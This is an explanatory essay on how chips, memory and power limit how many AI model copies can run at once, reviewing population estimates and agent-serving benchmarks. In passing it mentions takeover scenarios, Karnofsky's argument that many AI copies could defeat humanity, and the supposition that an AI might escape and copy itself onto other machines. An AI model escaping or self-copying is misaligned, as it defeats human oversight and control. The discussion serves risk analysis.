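# How hardware limits the number of AI copies that can run at once

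## What a running copy needs

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers. Copying the file takes almost no resources, but running the model takes chips built for AI calculations, fast memory to hold the numbers, and electricity. Each running session of the model, called a copy or instance, uses some of all three and has its own context (the text it has read and written so far). The AI population is the number of copies running at a given time, and the stock of hardware limits both that number and the speed of each copy. Economists care about this limit because copies might do the work of employees. People who study AI risk care because many of their scenarios involve very large numbers of AI systems doing research or acting against human control.

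Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is easier to copy than to run. It consists of about 1 trillion numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, counts half a byte for each in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which makes 500 gigabytes (GB). *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) describes a network card for servers with Nvidia's H100 chip that carries 50 GB per second. At that speed, the file could cross to another machine in about ten seconds, though disks and shared networks would probably stretch that to minutes. To run the model at a useful speed, the receiving machine has to keep all 500 GB in the fast memory of its chips. One H100 has 80 GB, so holding the file takes seven, with 60 GB left over for everything else.

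### Tokens, weights and the two stages of inference

Language models read and write text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. A model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, enormous quantities of text are passed through the model and the weights are adjusted along the way. Inference means using the trained model to produce output. The weights stay fixed during inference, so any number of copies can use the same set, and machines running different copies don't need to exchange weight updates.

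Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layers contain many alternative blocks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Each active parameter requires about two arithmetic operations per token (a multiplication and an addition), so a token takes about 64 billion operations, compared with 2 trillion if every parameter were active.

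This saving does not extend to memory, because different tokens need different experts. Erdil calculates that if each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts, the chance that a given expert stays idle across b tokens is (1 − 1/s)^b. If each token uses one expert in thirty and 100 copies each produce a token, only about 3% of the experts stay idle. Total parameters therefore determine how much memory a model needs, while active parameters determine how much arithmetic it needs. *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that total parameters can grow much faster than active ones. A model can therefore come to need much more memory without needing much more arithmetic.

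Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the weights. A pass for a single token involves little arithmetic relative to the data it moves, so the arithmetic units mostly sit idle while data arrives from memory. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the memory can deliver, therefore usually limits decoding speed.

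### What copies share and what they cannot

To produce the next token, the model uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, computed from every earlier token. Servers store these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the cache to "a private notebook" that grows by one entry per token and that the system rereads in full at every decoding step. All copies can share the weights, but copies with different histories need separate caches.

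*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size of the cache, in bytes, for one copy with numbers stored in 16 bits:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, storing both keys and values at two bytes per number, needs about 330 kilobytes (kB) for each token of context, or 33 GB for 100,000 tokens. Kimi K2.6 needs far less memory because it stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Epoch AI's figure of 280 megabytes (MB) for 8,000 tokens, at 8 bits per number, works out at 35 kB per token, or 3.5 GB for 100,000 tokens, which is about a ninth as much. Storing each number in one byte instead of two accounts for a factor of two, and the model's design accounts for the remaining factor of nearly five. Even so, the contexts of about 140 copies, at 100,000 tokens each, take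 up as much memory as the model's weights.

The cache also saves work for agents, which are copies that carry out multi-step tasks such as editing code and running tests. When a tool returns a result, the server reuses the stored history and runs prefill only on the new tokens. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this "append prefill".

The word "instance" can cause confusion. Engineers expand a service by loading the same weights onto more groups of chips. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026), like much of the engineering literature, calls each loaded set of weights an instance. One instance may serve hundreds of sessions, each of which counts as a copy.

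### Why batching makes copies cheap and then slow

Reading all the weights to produce one token for one copy would be wasteful, so servers produce one token for each of many copies in the same pass. The number of copies served together is the batch size. Current systems use continuous batching. *SLIM* (2026) explains that the server admits new requests and removes finished ones between passes, so that the batch stays full.

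Erdil reduces the economics to one line for the simplest case, a model that runs on a single chip, uses all its parameters for every token and has contexts short enough to ignore the cache:

time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the number of operations per second. The first term is the time to read the weights, which does not depend on how many copies share the pass. The second is the time for arithmetic, which grows with every copy added. The two are equal at a batch size of pC/(2B).

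An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on paper and takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB, which implies a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second. With one byte per parameter, the balance falls at about 300 copies. For a model of 8 billion parameters, the formula gives:

| Copies served together | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
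| 1 | 420 | 420 |
| 30 | 420 | 12,500 |
| 300 | 410 | 124,000 |
| 600 | 210 | 124,000 |
| 3,000 | 41 | 124,000 |

Up to about 300 copies, adding another barely slows the rest. Beyond that, total output stops growing, and more copies only divide it into smaller shares. Two analysts could therefore report that this chip runs 300 copies or 3,000 and be describing the same total output. The turning point depends on the model, the context length and the hardware. For a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips serving Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI puts it near 870 users at a fairly short context.

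Long contexts change the numbers drastically. In the last row of the table, 3,000 copies have to share the 72 GB that the weights leave free, which is 24 MB each. At Kimi K2.6's 35 kB per token that is under 700 tokens, perhaps a page of text. Agents need much more: the recorded coding sessions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes a hardware benchmark, have inputs of about 27,000 tokens on average. At that length the chip has room for about 76 copies. Every pass then reads the whole memory, which takes 24 milliseconds, so each copy gets about 42 tokens per second and the total is 3,200, roughly a fortieth of the maximum in the table. (Borrowing a large model's cache size for a small model makes this an illustration only, but the direction is right.)

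Engineers disagree about whether a chip reaches the limit of its memory capacity or its memory bandwidth first. According to *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), memory bounds the number of requests that one chip can serve at once, and *SLIM* likewise treats memory capacity as the ultimate cap on batch size. Erdil argues that efficient setups on Nvidia hardware generally do not run short of capacity. To give each copy much more than 42 tokens per second, an operator has to leave part of an H100's memory unread in each pass, so bandwidth becomes the limit before the memory is full. If the operator accepts slower copies, the memory can be filled, and then capacity is the limit. Each position seems right for the speeds it assumes. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, raises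 the achievable speed but does not remove the basic trade-off.

Operators can also speed up a model by spreading it over more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller share of the weights. The gain is limited because the chips have to exchange results within every layer. In a simplified mathematical model, Erdil finds that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, is fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens per second for each copy, and would slow down with more chips.

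All of these figures are upper limits. When Epoch AI fitted its theoretical model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, the best fit implied that the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated bandwidth.

### From the wafer to the grid connection

The fast memory in these examples is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes packaged with the processor. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the policy research institute IAPS, divides chipmaking into design, fabrication and packaging. Fabrication turns silicon wafers into processor dies. The dies for leading AI chips come from the most advanced wafers made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Memory makers separately stack memory chips to form HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that HBM is a compromise between on-chip memory, which is extremely fast but holds little, and ordinary computer memory, which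 is cheap but delivers data slowly. Packaging then joins the die and the memory stacks on one base. An H100 has a single processor die with six stacks around it, five of which are active in the common versions.

The finished package goes onto a board to become an accelerator, accelerators go into servers, and servers go into racks. The racks also need network switches, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, a building and land, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components* leaves out of the cost of a chip. The building needs its own generators or a connection to the electricity grid.

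Analysts usually add up this hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The unit is convenient but ignores memory, which is a serious flaw for counting copies. Inference capacity, the output that a stock of hardware can deliver for a stated model, context length and speed, can grow at quite a different rate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit calculation speed. According to an account of this work in the Russian technology press, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the estimated inference capacity of the older H200 but a much smaller lead in rated 8-bit speed. That estimate is theoretical and assumes agents with 262,000 tokens already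 in the cache. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of its estimated capacity.

Some links in this chain can be changed much faster than others. Chips already running in a data centre can switch jobs within hours, since the operator only has to stop a training run, load a finished model and start serving it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* describes developers using fleets of the same kind of chip for research, training and inference. This is the basis for the claim by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, that the resources used to train a model could then run millions of copies of it. But switching chips to inference gives only a one-time gain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, that about 44% of the company's computing went to inference. Moving the rest to inference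 would have multiplied its inference hardware by 2.3 and halted its training and research.

A company can also take over chips that others use now. This requires contracts and money and adds nothing to the world's total, but it lets a single developer grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows around fourfold a year, while the global stock tripled in 2025.

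New hardware is slow to add because chip and memory plants take years to build, and a large grid connection often does too. Existing plants can ship more chips in the meantime, but only if supplies of advanced processor dies, HBM and advanced packaging grow together, since a frontier chip needs all three, as Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* notes. Finished chips can't be used until a building with power and cooling is ready for them. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects the number of future agents from shipments of HBM, which it treats as the bottleneck in production, and adds that data-centre construction could delay the use of the chips. The scarcest input at a given time limits the number of copies, so having more of the others would not add any.

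### Sessions, agents and workers

The size of an AI population can mean three different things. The loosest is the number of sessions held in memory or on disk. A session whose user is away still has a KV cache, which the operator can move out of HBM. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes long agent conversations forcing systems to move caches to ordinary memory or solid-state disks. Disks are cheap, so operators can store far more sessions than the accelerators could serve at once, but the sessions on disk do no work.

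Concurrent agents are copies that work on multi-step tasks at the same time and at a stated minimum speed. Any count of them has to include that speed, for the reason shown in the table above. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes a curve for each system of total throughput against output speed per request. Its simulated agents pause after each tool call, typically for about a second, as real agents do. Epoch AI set its minimum at 35 tokens per second, a rough estimate of what users find acceptable.

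A human-equivalent worker is the AI running time needed to do one person's daily work, on tasks the AI can do. Estimates vary widely with the method. Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in a working day in two ways. The first starts from human thinking speed, around 380 words per minute, which gives 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks timed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work. Li and Bye compare hours instead of tokens. An agent that never stops runs 168 hours a week, about as much as four full-time employees.

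One copy that produces 42 tokens per second around the clock generates about 3.6 million tokens a day. It equals 15 workers by thinking speed, about four by hours, and between half a worker and four and a half by the METR tasks. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, even though the hardware and output are the same.

None of the conversions tests whether the copy could do the job. A November 2026 report by Kelly Hong, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, tried six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. The models included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the top two on Epoch AI's capability index. None met the report's standard for an employee.

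## Estimates by dividing computing power

Most published figures for the size of a future AI population come from dividing a stock of computing power, in operations per second, by the operations per second that one copy needs. This method ignores contexts, batch sizes and most of the other difficulties of serving a model, but it works for models that nobody has built yet because the analyst only has to guess two numbers. The answers range from a few thousand copies to several billion, mostly because analysts guess differently about how much computing power a copy needs and whose computers it can use.

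The estimates usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do virtually any intellectual work a human professional can. A typical estimate, from *From AGI to ASI* (2026), is that "perhaps millions or more" instances could run within a few years if AI levelled off near AGI while computing power kept growing.

### Karnofsky and Davidson

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the same computing power it took to train the system to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He used this estimate to argue that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity.

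A footnote gives the inputs as 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky adapted both numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power future AI will need, partly by comparison with the brain. His figure for running one copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training figure would give about 30 million years.

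The result is an amount of running time, so the number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. If the developer spread the training over a year, the same machines could run about 320 million copies simultaneously. If training took 100 days, the developer must have had 3.65 times as much hardware, enough for nearly 1.2 billion copies. Even the year-long training run would require 16 million H100s, all working at their full rated 8-bit speed.

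In *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the hardware used to train it. He took an outside estimate that OpenAI used 3 × 10^25 operations for the training and assumed that it lasted four months, which implies hardware doing about 3 × 10^18 useful operations per second. From the training total he also inferred that GPT-4 needs about 10^12 operations per token. At that rate, the hardware could process 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each.

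In a 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, Davidson gave the speed as ten words per second. That is about 13 tokens per second, which would mean 225,000 copies on the same hardware. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Davidson let the copies share their weights but made no allowance for the memory that each copy's own context takes up.

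He then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, which gives 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. If GPT-6 turned out to be as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, the company's research workforce would grow from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. "As good" has a strict meaning here, that every token from the model is worth a tenth of a second of the researcher's thought.

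### Why the size of the model cancels out

Davidson's tenfold growth follows from a simple ratio between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is 6ND. Producing a token with the finished model takes about 2N. The computing power of the training run could therefore produce

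6ND / 2N = 3D tokens,

three times as many as the model read during training. If training took T seconds and each copy produces r tokens per second, then

copies = 3D / (T × r)

A larger model takes more computing power to run, but the developer also needed more hardware to train it, and the two effects cancel. They also cancel for mixture-of-experts models, because N is then the number of active parameters in both the training and inference calculations.

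For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), with each copy running at ten tokens per second, the formula gives 45 trillion divided by 86.4 million, or about 520,000 copies. At 40 tokens per second, it gives about 130,000.

Davidson's inputs fit the same formula. They match a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, in line with the "Chinchilla scaling" rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, training takes 100 times as many operations. If training still takes four months, the developer needs 100 times the hardware. Each token takes ten times as many operations, so the hardware can run ten times as many copies, an increase that comes entirely from the extra data.

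### Where the ratio breaks down

The formula assumes that chips do as many useful operations per second when they serve a model as when they train it. Epoch AI assumes that inference achieves only 5% to 30% of a chip's rated speed, partly based on its estimates for two open models. Training achieves a larger share, but it commonly uses 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half its 8-bit speed. If training reaches 40% of the 16-bit rating, or 20% of the 8-bit rating, then applying Epoch AI's range to 8-bit inference changes the estimate from 520,000 copies to between 130,000 and 780,000. Agents probably belong near the bottom of that range, because chips decoding with long contexts usually have to wait for data from memory.

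Once memory is counted, the estimate depends on the model's size again. A model like Kimi K2.6, with 32 billion active parameters, would need about 840 H100s to train on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days at that efficiency. Together, those H100s have 67 terabytes of fast memory. Split among 520,000 copies, this gives each copy 130 MB, enough for about 3,700 tokens of context at Kimi K2.6's 35 kB per token. With the 27,000-token contexts of recorded coding sessions, the memory has room for about 71,000 copies, and fewer once the operator sets some aside for the weights.

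Those 71,000 copies could each run at up to 42 tokens per second, as in the earlier example of an H100 with a full memory. Their total output would then be 3 million tokens per second, compared with 5.2 million for the 520,000 copies. For agents, the ratio in this example overstates the number of copies by a factor of seven, but their total output by a factor of less than two.

Long reasoning reduces the work each copy does without changing the number of copies. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a METR software task that takes a person an hour. At ten tokens per second, a copy would need between three and 28 hours, so on such tasks 520,000 copies would match the output of roughly 19,000 to 190,000 people working at the same time. Each token is then worth between 0.004 and 0.04 seconds of human work, well below Davidson's figure of a tenth of a second. He did expect something like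 this for the earliest systems. In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds, he argued that AI would first match people on every task by using huge amounts of computing at runtime, so the AI workforce would start out smaller than the human one.

Reinforcement learning works in the other direction. In this stage of training, the developer lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts the weights according to how well it did. Each token that the model writes costs 2N operations to generate and about 6N to learn from. If it writes R tokens in all, the formula becomes

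copies = (3D + 4R) / (T × r)

If 5 trillion such tokens are added to the earlier example and all training still finishes in 100 days, the count rises from 520,000 to 750,000, because the developer needs a larger cluster but the model takes no more computing power to run. If the developer keeps the same cluster and trains for longer, the count doesn't change. This estimate is crude, since developers discard some attempts and generating them uses the chips inefficiently. Still, it shows that the number of tokens a model has read is no longer enough to work out how much hardware its developer has.

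### Starting from prices

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI companies would be able to run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers soon after AI could automate AI research, perhaps by the end of 2027. He worked out their output from the price of tokens instead of counting operations.

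Aschenbrenner assumed a fleet of tens of millions of A100s (the H100's predecessor) or their equivalent, at about $1 per hour each. OpenAI was charging $0.03 for a thousand tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so the price of one chip-hour bought about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, some 30 million chips would produce a trillion tokens per hour. He estimated human thought at 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 per hour, and rounded the result to 200 million human-equivalents. He reserved half the chips for experiments, which left 100 million human-equivalents.

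A price already includes most of the losses that the simple ratio misses, because a seller who wants to cover its costs has to charge for idle chips, full memory and slow decoding. But it also includes the seller's profit or subsidy, and it is the price of a 2024 model, so Aschenbrenner had to assume that a token from an AI researcher would cost about the same as one from GPT-4. His evidence was that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, despite being far more capable. Davidson had assumed that each generation would cost ten times as much per token as the one before.

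Aschenbrenner also considered running fewer copies at higher speed. He cited an estimate by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that an operator can replace k³ parallel copies with one that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. Assuming the copies already ran at five times human speed, Aschenbrenner estimated that this would allow about 1 million AI researchers at 100 times human speed.

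His estimate of a million researchers at 100 times human speed looks too high. The trade divides total output by k, so 100 million human-equivalents should shrink to 20 million, or 200,000 researchers at that speed. His figure holds only if the original 100 million were copies that each already did the work of five people. He also predicted 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed, but that assumed the researchers would first find large software improvements.

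Dario Amodei gave even less arithmetic for his claim that training hardware could run millions of instances. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that this matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027 and that each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A footnote explained the speed by noting that existing models could write a page in perhaps 20 seconds. In January 2026, he repeated the description in *The Adolescence of Technology* and asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) included the 50 million figure in its coverage of the essay, but Amodei offered it as an illustration ("imagine, say") and did not derive it.

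A copy that writes a 400-word page in 20 seconds produces about 27 tokens per second. By the ratio above, a developer that trained for 100 days could run 1 million copies at that speed on its training cluster if it had used roughly 77 trillion training tokens, or the equivalent in reinforcement learning. That total is about five times the 15 trillion in the example above and seems achievable for a frontier developer. Running 10 million copies would require ten times as many training tokens.

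### Four methods for one population

*Counting AGIs*, a post written for a course on AI safety, used several methods to estimate how many AGIs could run if progress stalled just after the first one appeared, for example because a government imposed a pause or a war cut off the supply of chips. Existing hardware would then limit the number of AGIs for some time.

They took Epoch AI's projections for the largest training run in each year, assumed that every run lasts 100 days, and worked out the hardware from that. For the cost of a copy they used several benchmarks of human speed, from typing (about 1.2 tokens per second) to Davidson's ten words per second. The methods give these results for 2030 at ten words per second (the brain method uses no word count):

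| Assumption about the cost of one copy | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Training and running costs keep the same ratio as for GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| A model 100 times GPT-4's size runs on 102 million H100-equivalents | 20 million |
| A copy needs as many operations per second as a human brain | 22 million |
| A token costs no more than it did for GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

The authors found the first row puzzling because it gives the same population regardless of the size of the training run, and they trusted it least. The ratio derived above explains this result. Training GPT-3 took 900 billion times as many operations as generating one token with it, and 900 billion is three times the 300 billion tokens it was trained on. Keeping that ratio fixed therefore assumes that the first AGI will be trained on no more tokens than GPT-3 was. With 15 trillion training tokens, the same method gives about 390,000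 copies.

The last row has the opposite problem. It assumes 9,000 times as much computing for training as GPT-4 had, but no increase in the computing needed per token. If the model stays the same size, the extra computing has to go into training on more tokens. GPT-4's 10 trillion training tokens (on Davidson's inputs) would become 90 quadrillion. Aschenbrenner mentions a large public collection of deduplicated web text that has about 30 trillion. Reinforcement learning or better algorithms could fill some of the gap, but they would have to fill nearly all of it for the population to reach the billions by 2030.

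The two middle rows give similar figures, though that could easily be a coincidence. The chip-based figure assumes that memory limits an H100 to about 15% of its theoretical speed. By the paper's calculation, the figure would rise from 20 million to 65 million if future chips reached 50%.

They also considered AI systems that need more tokens than people do for the same work. If a system needs 1,000 times as many, the brain-based estimate falls from 22 million to about 22,000. This adjustment matters more than any other in the post, and GPT-5's heavy token use suggests that some version of it is needed. The authors concluded that the first AGI population would probably be equivalent to between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human professionals, and most of their methods gave estimates in the upper part of that range.

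### OpenAI's digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI used this method to estimate OpenAI's capacity in tokens per day. It estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 480,000 ran models for users. After allowing for low utilisation, that hardware could do about 10^25 operations per day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. This gives between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens per day.

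Epoch AI then estimated the same quantity from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending around 4 billion messages per day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens per day, and adding a quarter for software developers who use the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. The combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion. As a check, Epoch AI cites reports that Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion per day. I expect this total includes text that the models only read, which would make the comparison loose, but the order of magnitude fits.

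Epoch AI converted tokens into workers using the two methods described earlier. The method based on human thinking speed equates 19 trillion tokens per day with about 80 million people, while the one based on the METR software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

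The estimate of nineteen trillion tokens per day can be used to check the older forecasts. It equals 220 million tokens per second, enough for 22 million copies at ten tokens per second each. Davidson had predicted 3 million copies of GPT-5, but he counted only the hardware used to train it. He expected GPT-5 to need about 10^13 operations per token, and Epoch AI's guess is at most a sixteenth of that. Aschenbrenner's assumption about operations per token was more accurate over this one generation.

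Aschenbrenner's fleet would have produced 24 trillion tokens per day, slightly more than the 19 trillion Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. But he expected this to take about 30 million A100s, at nine tokens per second each, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 460 per second for each H100-equivalent. Even allowing for the faster chip, he greatly underestimated how many tokens the hardware could produce. His conversion would equate OpenAI's tokens with the work of about 130 million people, while Epoch AI's equates them with the work of 7 million. Most of the disagreement between the two is therefore about how many tokens equal one person's work.

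Epoch AI also tried the brain-based method on the same hardware. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Dividing OpenAI's 10^25 operations per day by that rate gives about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 70 times larger than 100,000.

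Even a factor of 70 overstates the difference, because the brain-based method counts workers who never stop, while the other method's 7 million work eight-hour days. If both count eight-hour days, the brain-based method gives about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20. With Karnofsky's 10^14 operations per second, it gives 3.5 million, within a factor of two of Epoch AI's median. Carlsmith's figure is for the computing power that would be enough with software that may be very hard to write, so it doesn't predict what a language model will need, whereas the token-based method is at least based on systems that exist.

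### Whose computing power counts

Karnofsky, Davidson and *Counting AGIs* all start from the hardware that trained the model. For a company like OpenAI, this now seems to count far too little hardware. If GPT-5 has 100 billion active parameters, training it once on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's inference hardware performs in a day. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates that the best split between training and inference is about even, which would give a developer a second fleet about as large as the one it trains on. *Counting AGIs* allows for this second fleet by doubling its result if training stops.

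A reader of that post argued that its estimate should have started from most of the world's computing power. Someone might steal or leak the model, and people everywhere would then run it. The AI might escape and copy itself onto other machines, or rival companies might build their own. Even if none of this happened, a developer whose AI could do any remote job would earn more from a rented chip than other customers could, and would outbid them. If two such developers bid against each other, the chips would run AGIs whichever of them won.

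The authors replied that the period before this happened might be substantial, because a barely general AI is less likely to escape than a superhuman one and long-term contracts tie up some of the world's chips. They expected only a few companies to be near the frontier, so including rivals' AIs would multiply the population by perhaps two to four. They agreed that the developer could obtain more computing power over time, but doubted that anyone could say how fast. The reader answered that pausing development or halting chip production would not stop people from running an existing model on existing chips.

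The reader's argument is stronger for any date more than a few months after the first AGI, provided that the AGI can replace skilled workers and its developer is free to sell its services. The narrower base, the training cluster alone, suits the first weeks, or a government project that keeps the model on its own secure machines. An estimate from that base is best read as the number of copies at the start.

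The number of AI copies running at once also depends on demand. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimated the future number of AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality, once from projections of computing power and once from likely demand. Both approaches gave between millions and tens of billions over the coming decades, and he concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the hard limit. However, he counted systems whether or not they run at the same time, so a hundred virtual friends served by one model on one cluster count as a hundred. A companion that chats for half an hour a day needs a server for about a fiftieth of the time, so the same chips could support nearly 50 times as many companions as agents that run constantly, if users spread their conversations evenly over the day.

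## Benchmarks of how many agents a system can serve

To benchmark how many agents a system can serve, engineers load a model onto real chips, send it the kind of requests that agents produce, and count how many agents the system can keep up with. This avoids the guesswork of dividing total computing power by an estimate of what one copy needs. The counts vary widely. In two 2026 tests with different models, session lengths and speeds, each Nvidia GB300 chip served about 57 agents in one and a single agent in the other.

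### AA-AgentPerf

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that counts agents directly. The company recorded open models fixing problems in public code repositories, in sessions of up to 200 turns. The benchmark plays these recordings back to the system under test. Each simulated agent sends a request, waits for the answer, pauses for about as long as the tool call would take, then sends its next request with a longer history.

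At launch the benchmark used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, and set three levels of service:

| Minimum output speed for each request | Longest wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

A system passes a level if at least three quarters of its requests reach the required speed and at least 95% start within the time limit. The test keeps doubling the number of agents until the system fails, then tries numbers in between to find the largest that passes.

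Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a chip from Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. At those rates, a rack of 72 GB300s would serve about 4,100 agents and a server with eight H200s would serve about 11. It is unclear what speed these counts are based on. A machine-written summary on one Nvidia post gives a twentyfold lead per megawatt at the 180-token level, while another Nvidia post describes a large lead at 20 and 60 tokens.

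At any moment, only some of the agents in these counts are producing tokens. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* reports a median answer of about 150 tokens. At 20 tokens per second, an answer of that length takes 7.5 seconds, and the agent then pauses for about a second while its tool runs. At 180 tokens per second, the answer takes less than a second, so the agent spends more time waiting for its tools than writing.

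Per megawatt, the same results come to 61,400 agents for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200. These figures count only the power for the AI chip and its HBM, not for the CPUs, network and cooling that a data centre also needs. The two GB300 figures together imply 0.94 kilowatts per chip. In its submission to a later benchmark, Nvidia reported 60 kilowatts for 48 GB300s, or 1.25 kilowatts each. At that power, a megawatt would serve 46,000 agents, and powering the building's cooling would probably lower the number further.

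The gap between the two chips also depends on who tuned the software. Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 configuration and warned that it might have more room for improvement. Configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro were improving almost daily at the time, so the H200 can probably do better than 1.4.

Artificial Analysis has since stopped searching for the largest number of agents and instead publishes the throughput curves described earlier, measured at a fixed set of loads. The throughput counts both input and output tokens, including input the system only has to fetch from its KV cache. Inputs average 27,000 tokens and the median answer is 150, so output makes up well under 1% of the total. Dividing the new throughput figures by an agent's output speed would therefore overstate the number of agents a hundredfold or more.

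### The same chip with one agent

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, gives a much lower count. Its new test for agents, MLPerf Endpoints, uses coding sessions and office workflows. In the sessions with more than ten responses, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. NVIDIA (2026) reported these results for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second:

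| | GB300 | Vera Rubin (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Queries served at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Queries per chip | 1 | 32 |
| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Average speed for each user (tokens per second) | 56 | 50 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 60 | 101 |

Vera Rubin is the generation after the GB300. MLCommons has verified the GB300 results but not yet the Vera Rubin results, which could still change in peer review.

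A GB300 served 57.5 agents in AA-AgentPerf and one here. Kimi K3 has less than twice the parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the contexts are perhaps several times as long, so these differences don't seem large enough to explain the gap. More likely, 50 tokens per second was close to this GB300 setup's top speed for Kimi K3, and it could reach that speed only with very few queries running at once. If so, it would serve many more agents at 20 or 30 tokens per second.

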